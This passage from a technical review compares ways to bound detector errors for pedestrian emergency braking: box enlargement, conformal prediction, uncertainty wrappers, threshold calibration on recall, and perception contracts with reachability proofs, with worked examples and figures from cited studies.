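One dimension is enough to find the answer. Suppose an object spans pixels 0 to 100 and the prediction spans 0 to 50. The overlap is 50 and the union is 100, so the IoU is 0.5. The prediction is centred at 25 and extends 25 pixels each way. To reach the far end of the object, it must extend 75 pixels from its centre, so it has to grow by a factor of 3. It then runs from −50 to 100, which covers the object and 50 pixels of empty road on the other side.

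Other errors with the same IoU need less. If the prediction has the right length but sits 33 pixels too far to one side, a factor of 1.67 is enough, and if it is half as long but centred on the object, the factor is 2. The worst case is a prediction that is both too short and off to one side. For an object of length $l$ and a prediction of length $\rho l$, half the prediction's length has to grow by the missing $(1-\rho)l$:

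$$k=\frac{\rho l/2+(1-\rho)l}{\rho l/2}=\frac{2-\rho}{\rho}$$

Schuster and colleagues prove that the same factor works for rectangles, starting from the intersection of the two boxes. The union is at least as large as the true box, so the true box's area is at most the intersection's area divided by $\rho$. If the true box is $r_x$ times as wide and $r_y$ times as high as the intersection, then $r_x r_y\le 1/\rho$. Neither ratio can be below 1, so neither can exceed $1/\rho$, and the problem along each axis is no worse than in the one-dimensional example. Enlarging the intersection by $k$ therefore covers the true box. The predicted box contains the intersection and still does after both are enlarged by $k$, so the enlarged prediction also covers the true box. No smaller factor works in general, because the one-dimensional example requires a factor of $k$.

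A factor of 3 would be ruinous for a system that infers distance from the height of the box. A perfect box around a pedestrian at 40 m would put the pedestrian at 13 m, and at 50 km/h the car would brake for anyone nearer than about 49 m. But a distance estimate does not need the whole box to be covered. The same inequalities show that the true height lies between $\rho$ and $1/\rho$ times the predicted height, so a report of 18 m means a true distance between $18\rho$ and $18/\rho$. With a minimum IoU of 0.5 that is 9 to 36 m, which is useless. With 0.9 it is 16.2 to 20 m, and the lower end falls almost exactly on the stopping limit at 50 km/h. (This assumes that the system knows how tall the pedestrian is. If it doesn't, the region has to be wider.)

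Schuster and colleagues also measured the factors that a real detector needs. They trained YOLOv5s, a small and fast detector, on images from the CARLA simulator and recorded how much the predicted boxes around cars had to widen to cover the true ones:

| Minimum IoU | Worst-case factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
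| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

Most boxes need hardly any enlargement, but at every tested threshold below 0.9, the largest enlargement factor is more than six standard deviations above the mean. The mean plus a few standard deviations is therefore not a safe substitute for the theorem. The measurements also come from the training images, and the errors on new images are probably larger.

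The motion planner may already keep a fixed buffer around every object, and then the box can grow less. With a buffer of $X$ metres on each side and an object at most $W$ metres wide, the remaining factor is

$$k_{res}=\max\left(k-\frac{2X}{W},\,1\right)$$

The widest view of a car is its diagonal, which is 7.43 m for the largest car that German law allows. At that width, a buffer of 0.5 m lowers the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. For a pedestrian 1 m wide, the same buffer would lower the factor to 2. With a minimum IoU of 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 m makes enlargement unnecessary even for cars. The buffer extends sideways, so it helps determine whether someone is in the car's path but not how far away they are.

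The weak point is the assumption that every predicted box has at least a given IoU with the true box. Nobody can check this on the road, where there is no true box to compare with. A factor derived for an IoU of 0.5 does not hold for a box with an IoU of 0.3, and no factor is large enough for a missed pedestrian, where the IoU is 0. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects and false detections to future work.

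### Reading the margin off held-out errors

Conformal prediction replaces the assumed worst case with measured errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a way to get sets that contain the truth with a chosen probability from any trained model, without assumptions about the model or the distribution of its errors. The common version needs $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. The engineer runs the detector on them, sorts the errors by size, and takes as the margin $\hat q$ the error with the rank

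$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of regions that may miss the truth. The region is the detector's output plus or minus $\hat q$.

With 999 errors and $\alpha=5\%$, the rank is $1000\times0.95=950$, so the margin is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 3 m, a perception output of 18 m gets the region 15 to 21 m.

If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that every order of the 1,000 examples is equally probable, then the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has a 95% probability of taking one of the first 950 places, and in exactly those cases it is no larger than the margin. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and however accurate the detector is.

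Braking in time depends mainly on the lower end of the region. An engineer can therefore rank the signed errors (reported minus true distance) and use the 950th smallest to set that end. The 5% of cases allowed to fall outside the region are then all pedestrians nearer than its lower end, and if the errors are symmetric, this end moves closer to the reported distance.

If each of a box's four coordinates may be wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the coordinates, so each gets 1.25%. The rank is then $1000\times0.9875=987.5$, which rounds up to the 988th smallest error. Only 11 of the 999 errors lie above it, so a few bad labels can noticeably shift the margin. Each box can instead be reduced to a single number, the largest distance by which the true box extends past the predicted box on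 any side, which returns the rank to the 950th. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses this number, the signed Hausdorff distance, to match predictions to true boxes.

Strict allowances need a lot of data because the rank must not exceed $n$, which means $n$ must be at least $1/\alpha-1$. Allowing one violation in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 errors, and with that minimum, the margin is the largest of them.

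The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but a manufacturer ships a predictor calibrated on only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a guarantee for the coverage of a single calibrated predictor. The difference matters mostly for small calibration sets. If the errors are continuous, the coverage of a single calibrated predictor follows a beta distribution. With 99 errors, there is a 5% chance that coverage is below 91%, and with 999 errors, there is a 5% chance that it is below 93.8%.

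### Making the region fit the picture

A fixed margin in pixels changes the apparent distance of a far pedestrian more than that of a near one. If a 1.7 m person appears 94 pixels tall at 18 m, the same person appears 34 pixels tall at 50 m. Adding 5 pixels above and below the box reduces the apparent distance from 18 m to 16.3 m in the first case and from 50 m to 38.6 m in the second. Andéol and colleagues compare such additive margins with multiplicative ones, which grow with the box. For DETR, a transformer-based detector, the multiplicative margins were slightly tighter. The corrected boxes were on average 1.056 times the size of the originals, compared with 1.094 for additive margins.

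The choice of guarantee made a much bigger difference. Requiring an average of 95% of the true boxes in an image to lie entirely inside their corrected boxes took a ratio of 1.578, while requiring an average of 95% of their area to lie inside took only 1.056. The area guarantee is weak, however, because it holds even if the system covers nineteen pedestrians completely and the twentieth not at all.

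Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, adjust the interval width to the difficulty of each image. Their detector, EfficientDet-d0, outputs each coordinate and an estimated spread $\hat\sigma(x)$ for it. They divide each calibration error by its $\hat\sigma(x)$ before ranking, and the interval for a new prediction extends $\hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)$ on either side. The guarantee holds even if the estimates $\hat\sigma$ are inaccurate, but the scaling helps only if they are larger where errors are larger.

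They tested this on three sets of driving images, with an allowance of 10% per coordinate:

| Dataset | Coverage, fixed width | Coverage, scaled | IoU of outer and true box, fixed width | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

The scaled regions are clearly tighter, but the coverage in both columns is far below what emergency braking would need. Allowing a 10% miss rate on each of the four coordinates guarantees only 60% coverage of the whole box, because the misses can add up to 40%. The measured coverage is higher because the four errors tend to occur together (independent errors would give about 66%). Still, more than a quarter of the true boxes lie partly outside their regions. Allowing only 5% per coordinate raised coverage on KITTI to 88% for both kinds of region, but lowered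 the IoU to 59% for fixed widths and 70% for scaled ones.

That variant also puts a region around the class. The detector outputs a set of labels, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}, and the box gets the largest margin of any class in the set. With an allowance of 1% on KITTI, a standard method produced sets of 3.46 classes on average. A method that penalizes large sets averaged 1.77 classes, and its sets still contained the true class in 99.85% of cases. For braking, a larger set matters only if it includes both a pedestrian and something the car can safely ignore, which makes the detection a boundary case.

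### Error bounds by condition

An uncertainty wrapper starts from a fixed definition of a correct output and computes an upper bound on the probability of an incorrect one, whereas conformal prediction fixes the probability and computes the width of the region. The wrapper's region is therefore a range of error probabilities. Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the idea and separated three sources of error: the model itself, the quality of its input, and use outside the conditions for which the model was built.

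The part that deals with input quality is a decision tree. It asks a few questions that a person can follow (is it raining, is the pedestrian more than 11 m away, how much of the body is hidden?) and sorts the cases into groups with similar error rates. A separate calibration set then supplies the counts of right and wrong outputs in each group, and from these the wrapper computes a bound that holds with a chosen confidence. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes a calibration with at least 200 cases per group and a confidence of 99.9%. For a group with $m$ cases and no errors, the binomial bound at that confidence is

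$$1-0.001^{1/m}$$

which is 3.4% for 200 cases. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, a group needs about 6,900 cases without a single error.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, built wrappers for a YOLOv3 pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The pedestrians were up to 25 m away, and the weather for calibration and testing was drawn from ten years of German records. They calibrated on about 400,000 cases, with a confidence of 99.99%. The detector was wrong in about 28% of all cases, but in a simplified tree from their slides, the estimates for individual groups of cases range from 5% to 93%.

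A tree's estimate can jump when an input barely changes. In the same slides, moving a pedestrian from 11.450 to 11.451 raises the estimate from 16% to 43%. If the distances are in metres, a one-millimetre change would flip a braking rule whose threshold lies between those estimates. Gerber and colleagues tried five softer models that blend neighbouring groups, and all five measured as much more overconfident than the plain tree. These overconfidence figures probably exaggerate the difference. They seem to come from grouping cases with identical estimates, and a soft model gives nearly every case its own estimate, so nearly every group contains a single hit or miss. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, doesn't depend on grouping. By that measure, a random forest was slightly better than the tree (0.119 against 0.122) and the softest models were worse (0.162).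 The plain tree is still the sensible choice, mainly because people can inspect the group behind each of its bounds.

These bounds have two limitations for braking. First, Gerber and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its IoU was at least 0.25, and by the theorem above, a box with an IoU of 0.25 may have to grow by a factor of 7 to cover the pedestrian. Second, the tree takes the pedestrian's distance and visibility as inputs. The simulator provides these for every pedestrian, including those the detector misses, but on the road there is no distance to enter when the detector reports nobody.

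### Pedestrians without a box

A margin can be added to a box only if the detector produces one. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and its regions contain the true position for 95% of those 80. The reported coverage is then 95%, although only 76 of the 100 pedestrians are inside a region. A coverage figure leaves out missed pedestrians if its denominator is the number of predictions or matched detections. Ries and colleagues, for instance, count their datasets in predictions.

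The detector's confidence threshold largely decides how many objects it misses, so the threshold has to be calibrated too, on recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). Conformal risk control does this. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a region contains the truth with a loss $L_i$ between 0 and $B$, which must not increase as a setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. For the threshold, $L_i$ is the share of objects that the detector misses in image $i$, so $B=1$, and a larger $\lambda$ means a lower threshold. The rule takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

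$$L_1(\lambda)+L_2(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B\le\alpha\,(n+1)$$

The added $B$ covers the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 999 calibration images and an allowance of 2%, the losses on those images may total at most 19.

Andéol and colleagues calibrate the threshold before the margins and class sets, because lowering it adds boxes and changes which box is matched to which object. Their two threshold losses compare only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so an image with one pedestrian and one box around a tree would pass. The missed pedestrian is counted only in the second step, which checks whether a box covers each object. With an allowance of 2%, DETR kept about 19 boxes per image under the milder loss and 26 under the stricter one.

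*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the threshold step to bad weather, with a loss that counts an object as found only if a box of the right class overlaps it. The paper uses a large detector, YOLOv8x, without changing it, and allows up to 20% of objects to be missed. On real images of fog, rain, sand and snow, thresholds calibrated separately for each kind of weather kept misses at 18.8 to 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night there were far more false alarms, between 43 and 117 per image. A braking rule that reacted to single boxes would be unusable at that rate, so tracking or a second sensor has to remove nearly all the false alarms without also removing real pedestrians.

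A 20% allowance is generous, but it cannot go much lower, because the detector produced no matching box for between 11 and 18% of the objects, even at a confidence threshold of 0.001. No threshold can meet an allowance below that share, so a team that needs 5% has to improve the detector or add a sensor.

Taylor and colleagues also propose to make the price an input. The engineer states how many false alarms, $\lambda$, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that is real with probability $p$ costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$, so the best rule keeps the box if

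$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda=10$, the threshold is 9.1%. Setting the threshold through $\lambda$ is clearer than using 50% out of habit, but it puts no limit on misses. The plan is to add one by calibrating $\lambda$ with conformal risk control.

### Good averages and bad nights

All of these guarantees hold on average over the calibration conditions. If 90% of the calibration pedestrians appear by day, coverage of 97% by day and 77% at night still averages 95%. Coverage also varies with distance. A box that is 10% too short adds 1.7 m to the estimated distance of a pedestrian at 15 m and 4.4 m at 40 m, so a 3 m margin covers only the first error. In the weather study, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of the objects in fog and exceeded the 20% allowance in 98% of 200 random splits of the data.

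Andéol and colleagues point out that the ideal guarantee, which would hold for each individual image, is impossible without further assumptions. An engineer can instead calibrate and report coverage separately for each group of conditions. Ries and colleagues cite a recommendation of about 1,000 calibration examples per class. If the same number applies to conditions, then two light levels, four kinds of weather and four distance bands make 32 groups, which need 32,000 labelled pedestrians in total. Hardly anyone has 1,000 examples for a group such as pedestrians at 40 m in snow at night.

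The car must also determine which group it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognize the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate fog, the only condition in which the common threshold had failed.

### When the road differs from the calibration data

Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, an assumption that driving data fit poorly in several ways. Neighbouring frames of a video show the same pedestrian in nearly the same pose, so 999 errors from ten encounters carry little more information than ten errors from separate encounters. A wrapper's binomial bounds have the same problem because they treat every case as an independent trial. Gerber and colleagues kept each recorded sequence entirely in either the calibration or the test set, which makes the test fair, but the cases within a sequence are still not independent.

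Recorded drives also contain few examples of the last second or two before a collision, when emergency braking acts, because most come from drivers who kept well clear of pedestrians.

The guarantee can also fail when driving conditions change. A threshold that Taylor and colleagues calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night, when the allowance was 20%. In theory, the average loss can exceed the allowance by up to $B$ times the summed statistical distance between the calibration and road distributions. Nobody knows that distance in practice, so the formula mostly explains why the guarantee no longer holds.

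A change from the calibration conditions can also make regions too wide, which for AEB means braking for people who are in no danger. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), which deals with predicted vehicle paths, reports that regions calibrated on slow vehicles had coverage of 89.7% for slow vehicles and 99.8% for fast ones, whose paths are straighter and so easier to predict. The paper treats the result as a sign of robustness, but a margin calibrated on the fast vehicles would presumably have been too narrow for the slow ones.

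Claims of robustness to new conditions also need care because the calibration data may come from those same conditions. The zonotope paper also reports an average coverage of 90.9%, against a target of 90%, on scenes that the model had never seen, but only after calibration on half of the images from each new scene. Ries and colleagues likewise describe random splits within each dataset, so in their CODA results the detector was new to the dataset but the calibration images came from it. Both results support recalibrating for new conditions, but they don't show that a margin calibrated under earlier conditions would still hold.

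The most direct way to detect a problem is to count how many pedestrians fall outside their regions in fresh labelled data. With 95% coverage, about 50 of 1,000 independent pedestrians should do so, and 80 would be unlikely to be due to chance. Without labels, the system can wait until a pedestrian is close, work out how far away they were a second earlier, and check whether the earlier region contained that distance. This check works only for pedestrians that the detector eventually found. Probabilities can also drift. In fog, 17% of the boxes to which Taylor and colleagues' model gave a probability near 9.1% were real, so its probabilities there were too low and it would have dropped too many detections.

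A wide conformal margin can also be a sign of a defective detector, because the margin grows to compensate for almost any defect. When Taylor and colleagues reproduced the experiments of Andéol and colleagues with YOLOv8x, they got a size ratio of 1.24 in one configuration where the original reported 4.54. The most likely cause they found was a bug in the published code, which places boxes far from their objects when it processes images of different sizes in one batch. In a smaller run with a batch size of eight, the ratio rose to 4.70. The risks in the original results were still at or near their allowed levels, so they did not reveal the bug.

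### What speaks for each construction

The guarantee from box enlargement holds for every picture in which the IoU assumption is true, not just on average. The method can also be used in reverse to set a minimum IoU that a supplier can test against. If the planner can tolerate boxes 1.5 times their size, the detector needs an IoU of at least $2/(1+1.5)=0.8$. As a margin in a running car, enlargement makes sense only for detectors that reliably reach 0.8 or 0.9, and only for judging whether someone is in the car's path.

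Conformal prediction is the better tool for the distance itself. The engineer can calibrate directly on errors in metres, which reflect everything that goes wrong between the image and the estimate, such as a bounding box that is too short, an unusually tall pedestrian or a sloping road. The method adds almost no computation at run time and works with a purchased detector whose internals the manufacturer cannot inspect. Using a separate margin for each distance band justifies the extra data it requires. Safety proofs may need margins that also vary with the state of the vehicle.

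Wrappers are most useful where error rates differ strongly between conditions the car can sense. Their bounds on missed detections, by distance and weather, are also roughly the inputs needed to calculate the collision probability. A wrapper can include a check that the car is still within its intended conditions, which the other two constructions lack, though the time-series study omitted this check.

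An AEB team will probably want more than one of these methods. It would first calibrate the detector's threshold on recall for each condition, because every later margin depends on which boxes pass that threshold. It would then set margins in metres for the pedestrians the detector reports. For pedestrians the detector misses at every threshold, the team needs either a radar that finds them or a miss rate it is prepared to defend.

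## Proving safety for every state the uncertainty region allows

For the pedestrian at 18 m, a short table of true distances was enough to check safety, because the system braked at once. In a real approach, the detector reports a new distance ten times a second, each report has its own error, and the controller reacts to every report. A safety proof has to cover every sequence of errors that the uncertainty regions allow. The proof needs no images, because the regions already describe what the detector may report.

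### Replacing the detector with a set

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, take the camera and the network out of the loop and put a function $M$ in their place. For each true state $x$, $M(x)$ is the set of outputs that the detector might produce there. With the vehicle model $f$ and the controller $c$ as before, the loop becomes

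$$x(t+1)\in\{f(x(t),c(z))\mid z\in M(x(t))\}$$

An uncertainty region is constructed from the report and should contain the true state, whereas $M(x)$ is constructed from the true state and should contain the report. The two are equivalent when the margin is symmetric. For example, if every report is within 3 m of the true state, then the true state is within 3 m of every report.

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes all the states the vehicle can be in after one step, after two steps, and so on. The exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so the tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes or ellipsoids. If none of these shapes contains a collision, no permitted sequence of errors can cause one.

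For a simple braking rule, an engineer can do this by hand. Suppose the car from the earlier examples drives at 50 km/h, gets ten reports a second, and brakes fully to a standstill once a report is 20 m or less. Errors are at most 3 m. If a report is 3 m too short, the car may brake as early as 23 m from the pedestrian. If the reports are 3 m too long, it may still not brake when the true distance is just over 17 m. The next report comes 1.4 m later, at 15.6 m, and the car needs 16.2 m to stop. The set of final positions therefore runs from 6.8 m in front of the pedestrian to 0.6 m beyond, and the worst case is a collision at about 11 km/h. With a threshold of 20.7 m, the car stops in time for every permitted sequence of reports.

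### The two conditions on a perception contract

A function $M$ that is good enough for such a proof is a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: for every relevant state and environment, the detector's actual output lies in $M(x)$.
- Correctness: with $M$ in place of the detector, the vehicle meets its safety requirement from every initial state.

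If both hold, the real vehicle is safe. The contract has to cover every state the vehicle can reach, and the engineer uses the contract to compute those states. To get around this apparent circularity in the definition, the engineer can start with a crude overestimate of the states, such as every distance from 0 to 60 m.

Widening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove. Any detector conforms to a contract that allows every possible output, but no vehicle is safe under it. In the example, the 20 m threshold tolerates errors of up to 2.4 m. If the detector's errors reach 3 m, a 2.4 m contract fails on conformance and a 3 m contract fails on correctness, so either the detector or the braking rule has to change.

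Hsieh and colleagues divide the states into cells and fit a straight-line relation between the true values and the network's outputs in each cell, which absorbs any constant bias. Around the fitted value they draw the largest ball that contains no output capable of breaking the safety requirement. The resulting contract is safe by construction, and they then count how many of the network's actual outputs fall inside it. In simulated lane keeping with LaneNet, a lane-detection network, more than 90% of the outputs fell inside in some conditions, but the match was poor in parts of the state space. They attribute the poor match to their requirement that the tracking error never grow, which is stricter than staying in the lane.

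Li and colleagues start from the data instead. They choose the share of outputs that the contract should contain, fit its width accordingly, and then look for conditions under which the vehicle is provably safe. To be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the true share is at most $\epsilon$ below the measured one, they need

$$n=\frac{-\ln\delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

samples. For an aircraft that lands by camera, with $\epsilon=1\%$ and $\delta=0.1\%$, this gives about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and the contract contained 92.4% of the outputs. For a drone that flies through gates it contained 72.4%. (Strictly, the formula applies to a contract fixed before sampling, and they fitted theirs to the same samples.)

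Conformance requires every output to be inside the contract, and no amount of sampling can establish that. In 30 simulated landings, 29,590 of about 30,000 outputs were inside the contract, or about 14 violations per landing. All 30 aircraft still met the safety requirement, although one left the computed reachable set. The theorem's conclusion therefore held even though its assumption was false, presumably because an aircraft with a thousand outputs per landing has time to recover from a bad one. A car that gets six estimates before it has to brake has much less time to recover.

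### From one frame to a whole approach

Suppose an approach lasts 20 frames and the conformal margin from the last section covers the true value in 95% of cases in each frame. Adding the failure probabilities, as for the four coordinates of a box, gives $20\times5\%=100\%$, so this union bound doesn't guarantee coverage for a whole approach. In the worst case, every approach contains exactly one frame where the margin fails. If the failures were independent, 36% of approaches would have no such frame, and if they always occurred together, 95% would. We can't tell from the per-frame figure which of these cases holds.

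One remedy is to ask for 99.75% per frame, since $20\times0.25\%=5\%$. That takes at least 399 recorded approaches.

A better remedy is to calibrate on the largest error in each approach. The 399 approaches then give 399 errors, and the 380th smallest is a margin that covers all 20 frames of a new approach with 95% probability. Neighbouring frames can be arbitrarily similar, because only whole approaches have to be exchangeable. The minimum number of approaches also falls from 399 to 19.

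A single margin for the whole run has to be wide enough to cover the largest error in that run. Distance errors grow with distance, so the errors at 40 m set the margin at 15 m, where the car can least tolerate a wide margin.

### Margins that depend on the vehicle's state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the margin vary with the vehicle's state. Earlier methods let it vary with time, but perception error depends mostly on where the vehicle is and how it is moving. Images blur at high speed, for example, and LiDAR beams reflect badly at certain angles.

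They divide the state space into $M$ regions (here $M$ is a number, not the contract). For each region, they take the largest error from each run and use these values to calibrate the margin $\eta_i$ so that a new run exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha/M$. By the union bound over the regions, all errors of a new run stay within their margins with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A worst-case reachability analysis with these margins then gives sets that contain the whole run with probability at least $1-\alpha$, because a run can leave the sets only after some error has exceeded its margin.

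Dividing the allowed error $\alpha$ among regions requires fewer calibration runs than dividing it among time steps. With $\alpha=5\%$ and 90 steps, each step would need 99.94% coverage and at least 1,799 calibration runs. With seven regions, each needs 99.3% coverage and at least 139 runs.

In the braking example, suppose the errors are at most 2 m when the pedestrian is nearer than 20 m and at most 3 m beyond that. The car with the 20 m threshold then brakes no later than 16.6 m from the pedestrian and stops 0.4 m short. The more precise description of the errors makes it possible to prove safety without changing the detector or the braking rule.

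Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to regions in several dimensions and let each region have its own allowance $\alpha_i$, as long as these add up to $\alpha$. The regions are boxes, which straight cuts through the state space produce. To place the cuts, they minimize

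$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sum_{x_{j,t}\in D_i}\gamma^{t}\,w_i\,\eta_i$$

where $D_i$ is the set of recorded states in region $i$, $x_{j,t}$ is the state of run $j$ at time $t$, $w_i$ is the number of states in $D_i$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A wide margin therefore costs more in a region that runs visit often, and more early in a run, when the extra uncertainty still has time to spread.

This sum jumps whenever a cut moves past a recorded state, so gradient-based methods do not work. Geng and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with new sets that combine the cuts of two survivors, with some cuts changed at random. In the first case study, they used 500 runs to place the cuts and another 1,500 to calibrate the margins. If they had used the same runs for both, the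 cuts would have been fitted to chance patterns in the data and the margins would have been too narrow.

### Branches and run time

Regions make the reachability analysis harder. When a reachable set crosses the border between two regions, the tool has to follow each part separately with its own margin. The tool also has to split a set when some of the permitted outputs lead to one controller action and the rest to another, so the number of branches can grow exponentially.

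Geng and colleagues cap the number of branches. When the branches exceed the cap, the algorithm groups those whose centres lie close together and encloses each group in one larger set. The result is still valid because each larger set contains all the sets it replaces, but it also contains states that the vehicle cannot reach.

The method was tested on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car estimates its position from images, which were blurred for the test. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using LiDAR. The comparison method gives each time step its own margin. Size is the sum of the margins over all steps, so smaller is tighter. Coverage is the share of 2,000 new runs in which every error stayed within its margin, and the target was 95%.

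| System and method | Size of reachable sets | Time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2 regions | 9.845 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| Mountain Car, 4 regions | 5.266 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| Mountain Car, 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, best margins by time | 5.508 | 48 h | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 213 h | 97.5% |
| Racing car, best margins by time | 2.469 m² | 196 h | 94.6% |

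On Mountain Car, seven regions made the sets 21% smaller but took five times as long, and with two regions the method was much worse than the competing method. On the racing car, the difference in size was negligible, but the proof guaranteed a slightly larger distance from the wall (21 cm instead of 20) and coverage was higher. Letting the allowance vary between regions barely changed the size of the sets, which was 4.360 versus 4.362 with seven regions on Mountain Car.

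The racing car is more like emergency braking, because its controller steers fully left or fully right, just as an AEB system either brakes or doesn't. Most of its branches came from this switching, not from the uncertainty regions. With a cap of 25 branches, the analysis took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. With a cap of 100, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm. Raising the cap to 500 tripled the time but didn't increase the guaranteed distance. The car passes closest to the wall just after the corner, before there are many branches, so later branches only affected the size of the sets.

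The guarantee holds only for runs with the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as the calibration runs. If an engineer raises the braking threshold from 20 to 20.7 m, the car brakes earlier and the camera records a different sequence of pictures, so, strictly, the margins have to be recalculated from new runs. A 95% guarantee also leaves one approach in 20 uncovered, which is far too many for emergency braking.

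### When the reachable set touches the unsafe set

A boundary case appears in the output as a reachable set that lies partly inside the unsafe set. The car may really be able to hit the pedestrian. But the margins may also be wider than the detector's errors, or the enclosing shapes may include states that cannot occur. The refinement algorithm of Li and colleagues separates many of these cases, and simulation helps with the rest:

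1. Check whether the reachable set lies entirely outside the safe states at some moment. If so, every permitted sequence of outputs violates the requirement. The case is a counterexample, provided that the detector conforms to the contract.
2. If only part of the set lies outside, split the initial states, for example into narrower ranges of speed, and analyse each part. This removes much of the excess that comes from enclosing many states at once.
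3. Narrow the range of environments towards one in which the system is known to work, fit a new contract there, and repeat the analysis.
4. Run the real detector in simulation from the states that remain unresolved. A collision confirms the hazard, at least in the simulator. If there is none, the case remains open.

After twelve rounds of refinement, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions under which it could prove that the landing aircraft meets the requirement. For a second set of starting positions, it returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from those positions violated the requirement.

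The algorithm removed some bright conditions as well as dark ones. In normal ambient light, a sun at a certain angle made the runway too bright for the network to find its reference points, while in dimmer light the same sun helped. Eight of ten simulations in the removed conditions violated the requirement and two did not, so the algorithm also removed some safe conditions. Narrowing the environment helps in practice only if the vehicle can recognize the excluded conditions and stay out of them. This is harder for a car than for an aircraft, because a pilot can abandon a landing, while a car is already on the road when it meets a low sun.

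In the braking example, splitting the cases shows which error would cause the collision. The car brakes too late only if the detector overestimates the distance by more than 2.4 m in one frame between 17 and 17.6 m from the pedestrian. An engineer can collect labelled frames from that range and measure the detector's errors. If they never exceed 2 m, the margin was too wide, and a separate one for short distances will probably complete the proof. If errors of 2.5 m occur, the hazard is real and the braking threshold has to be raised.

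Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm always ends, provided that the contract converges to the detector's actual behaviour as the environment narrows and that the system meets or violates the requirement by some margin. If the car stops exactly at the pedestrian's feet, there is no margin, and refinement may go on forever.

### Missed pedestrians

This scheme handles distance errors well but not missed detections. If the detector sometimes fails to report a person who is there, the contract has to include "nobody" among the possible outputs. Because the contract doesn't specify how often each output occurs, it permits a sequence in which the detector misses the person in every frame. The car then never brakes, and the proof fails for every braking rule.

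An engineer could set a limit on consecutive misses and calibrate it as above, using the longest gap in each recorded approach. If the detector never misses more than three frames in a row, the braking threshold in the example has to rise from 20.7 to 24.8 m, and the car may then brake for a pedestrian who is still almost 28 m away. This approach works for a detector that misses a pedestrian intermittently, but the analysis needs probabilities to cover a pedestrian whom the system never detects.

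### Correcting the output while driving

Contracts can also help on the road, where the true state is unknown. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* turns the contract round and asks which true states could have produced the current output:

$$M^{-1}(z)=\{x\mid z\in M(x)\}$$

The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states. When perception reports a distance, that is the shortest distance in the region. The argument for safety is that braking that is hard enough for a nearer pedestrian is also hard enough for one farther away.

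In practice, the paper uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate the set of possible states. The network's weights are probability distributions, so it gives a different answer each time it is queried, and the set consists of many such answers. The network was trained on about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states. In new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

The test was of adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, not emergency braking. The uncorrected system failed 45 simulated scenarios, and the correction prevented the collision or lane departure in 33 of them. The paper reports that in the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some steering controllers evidently tolerate a violated contract much better than others. On the same tracks and in the same weather, the correction prevented all 15 failures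 with one controller, 12 of 15 with another, and only 6 of 15 with the third.

The corrected runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception. That is a small delay for cruise control, where caution means a slightly larger gap. For AEB, the main drawback of caution is braking for no reason, which travel time would not measure.

### Proofs about the network itself

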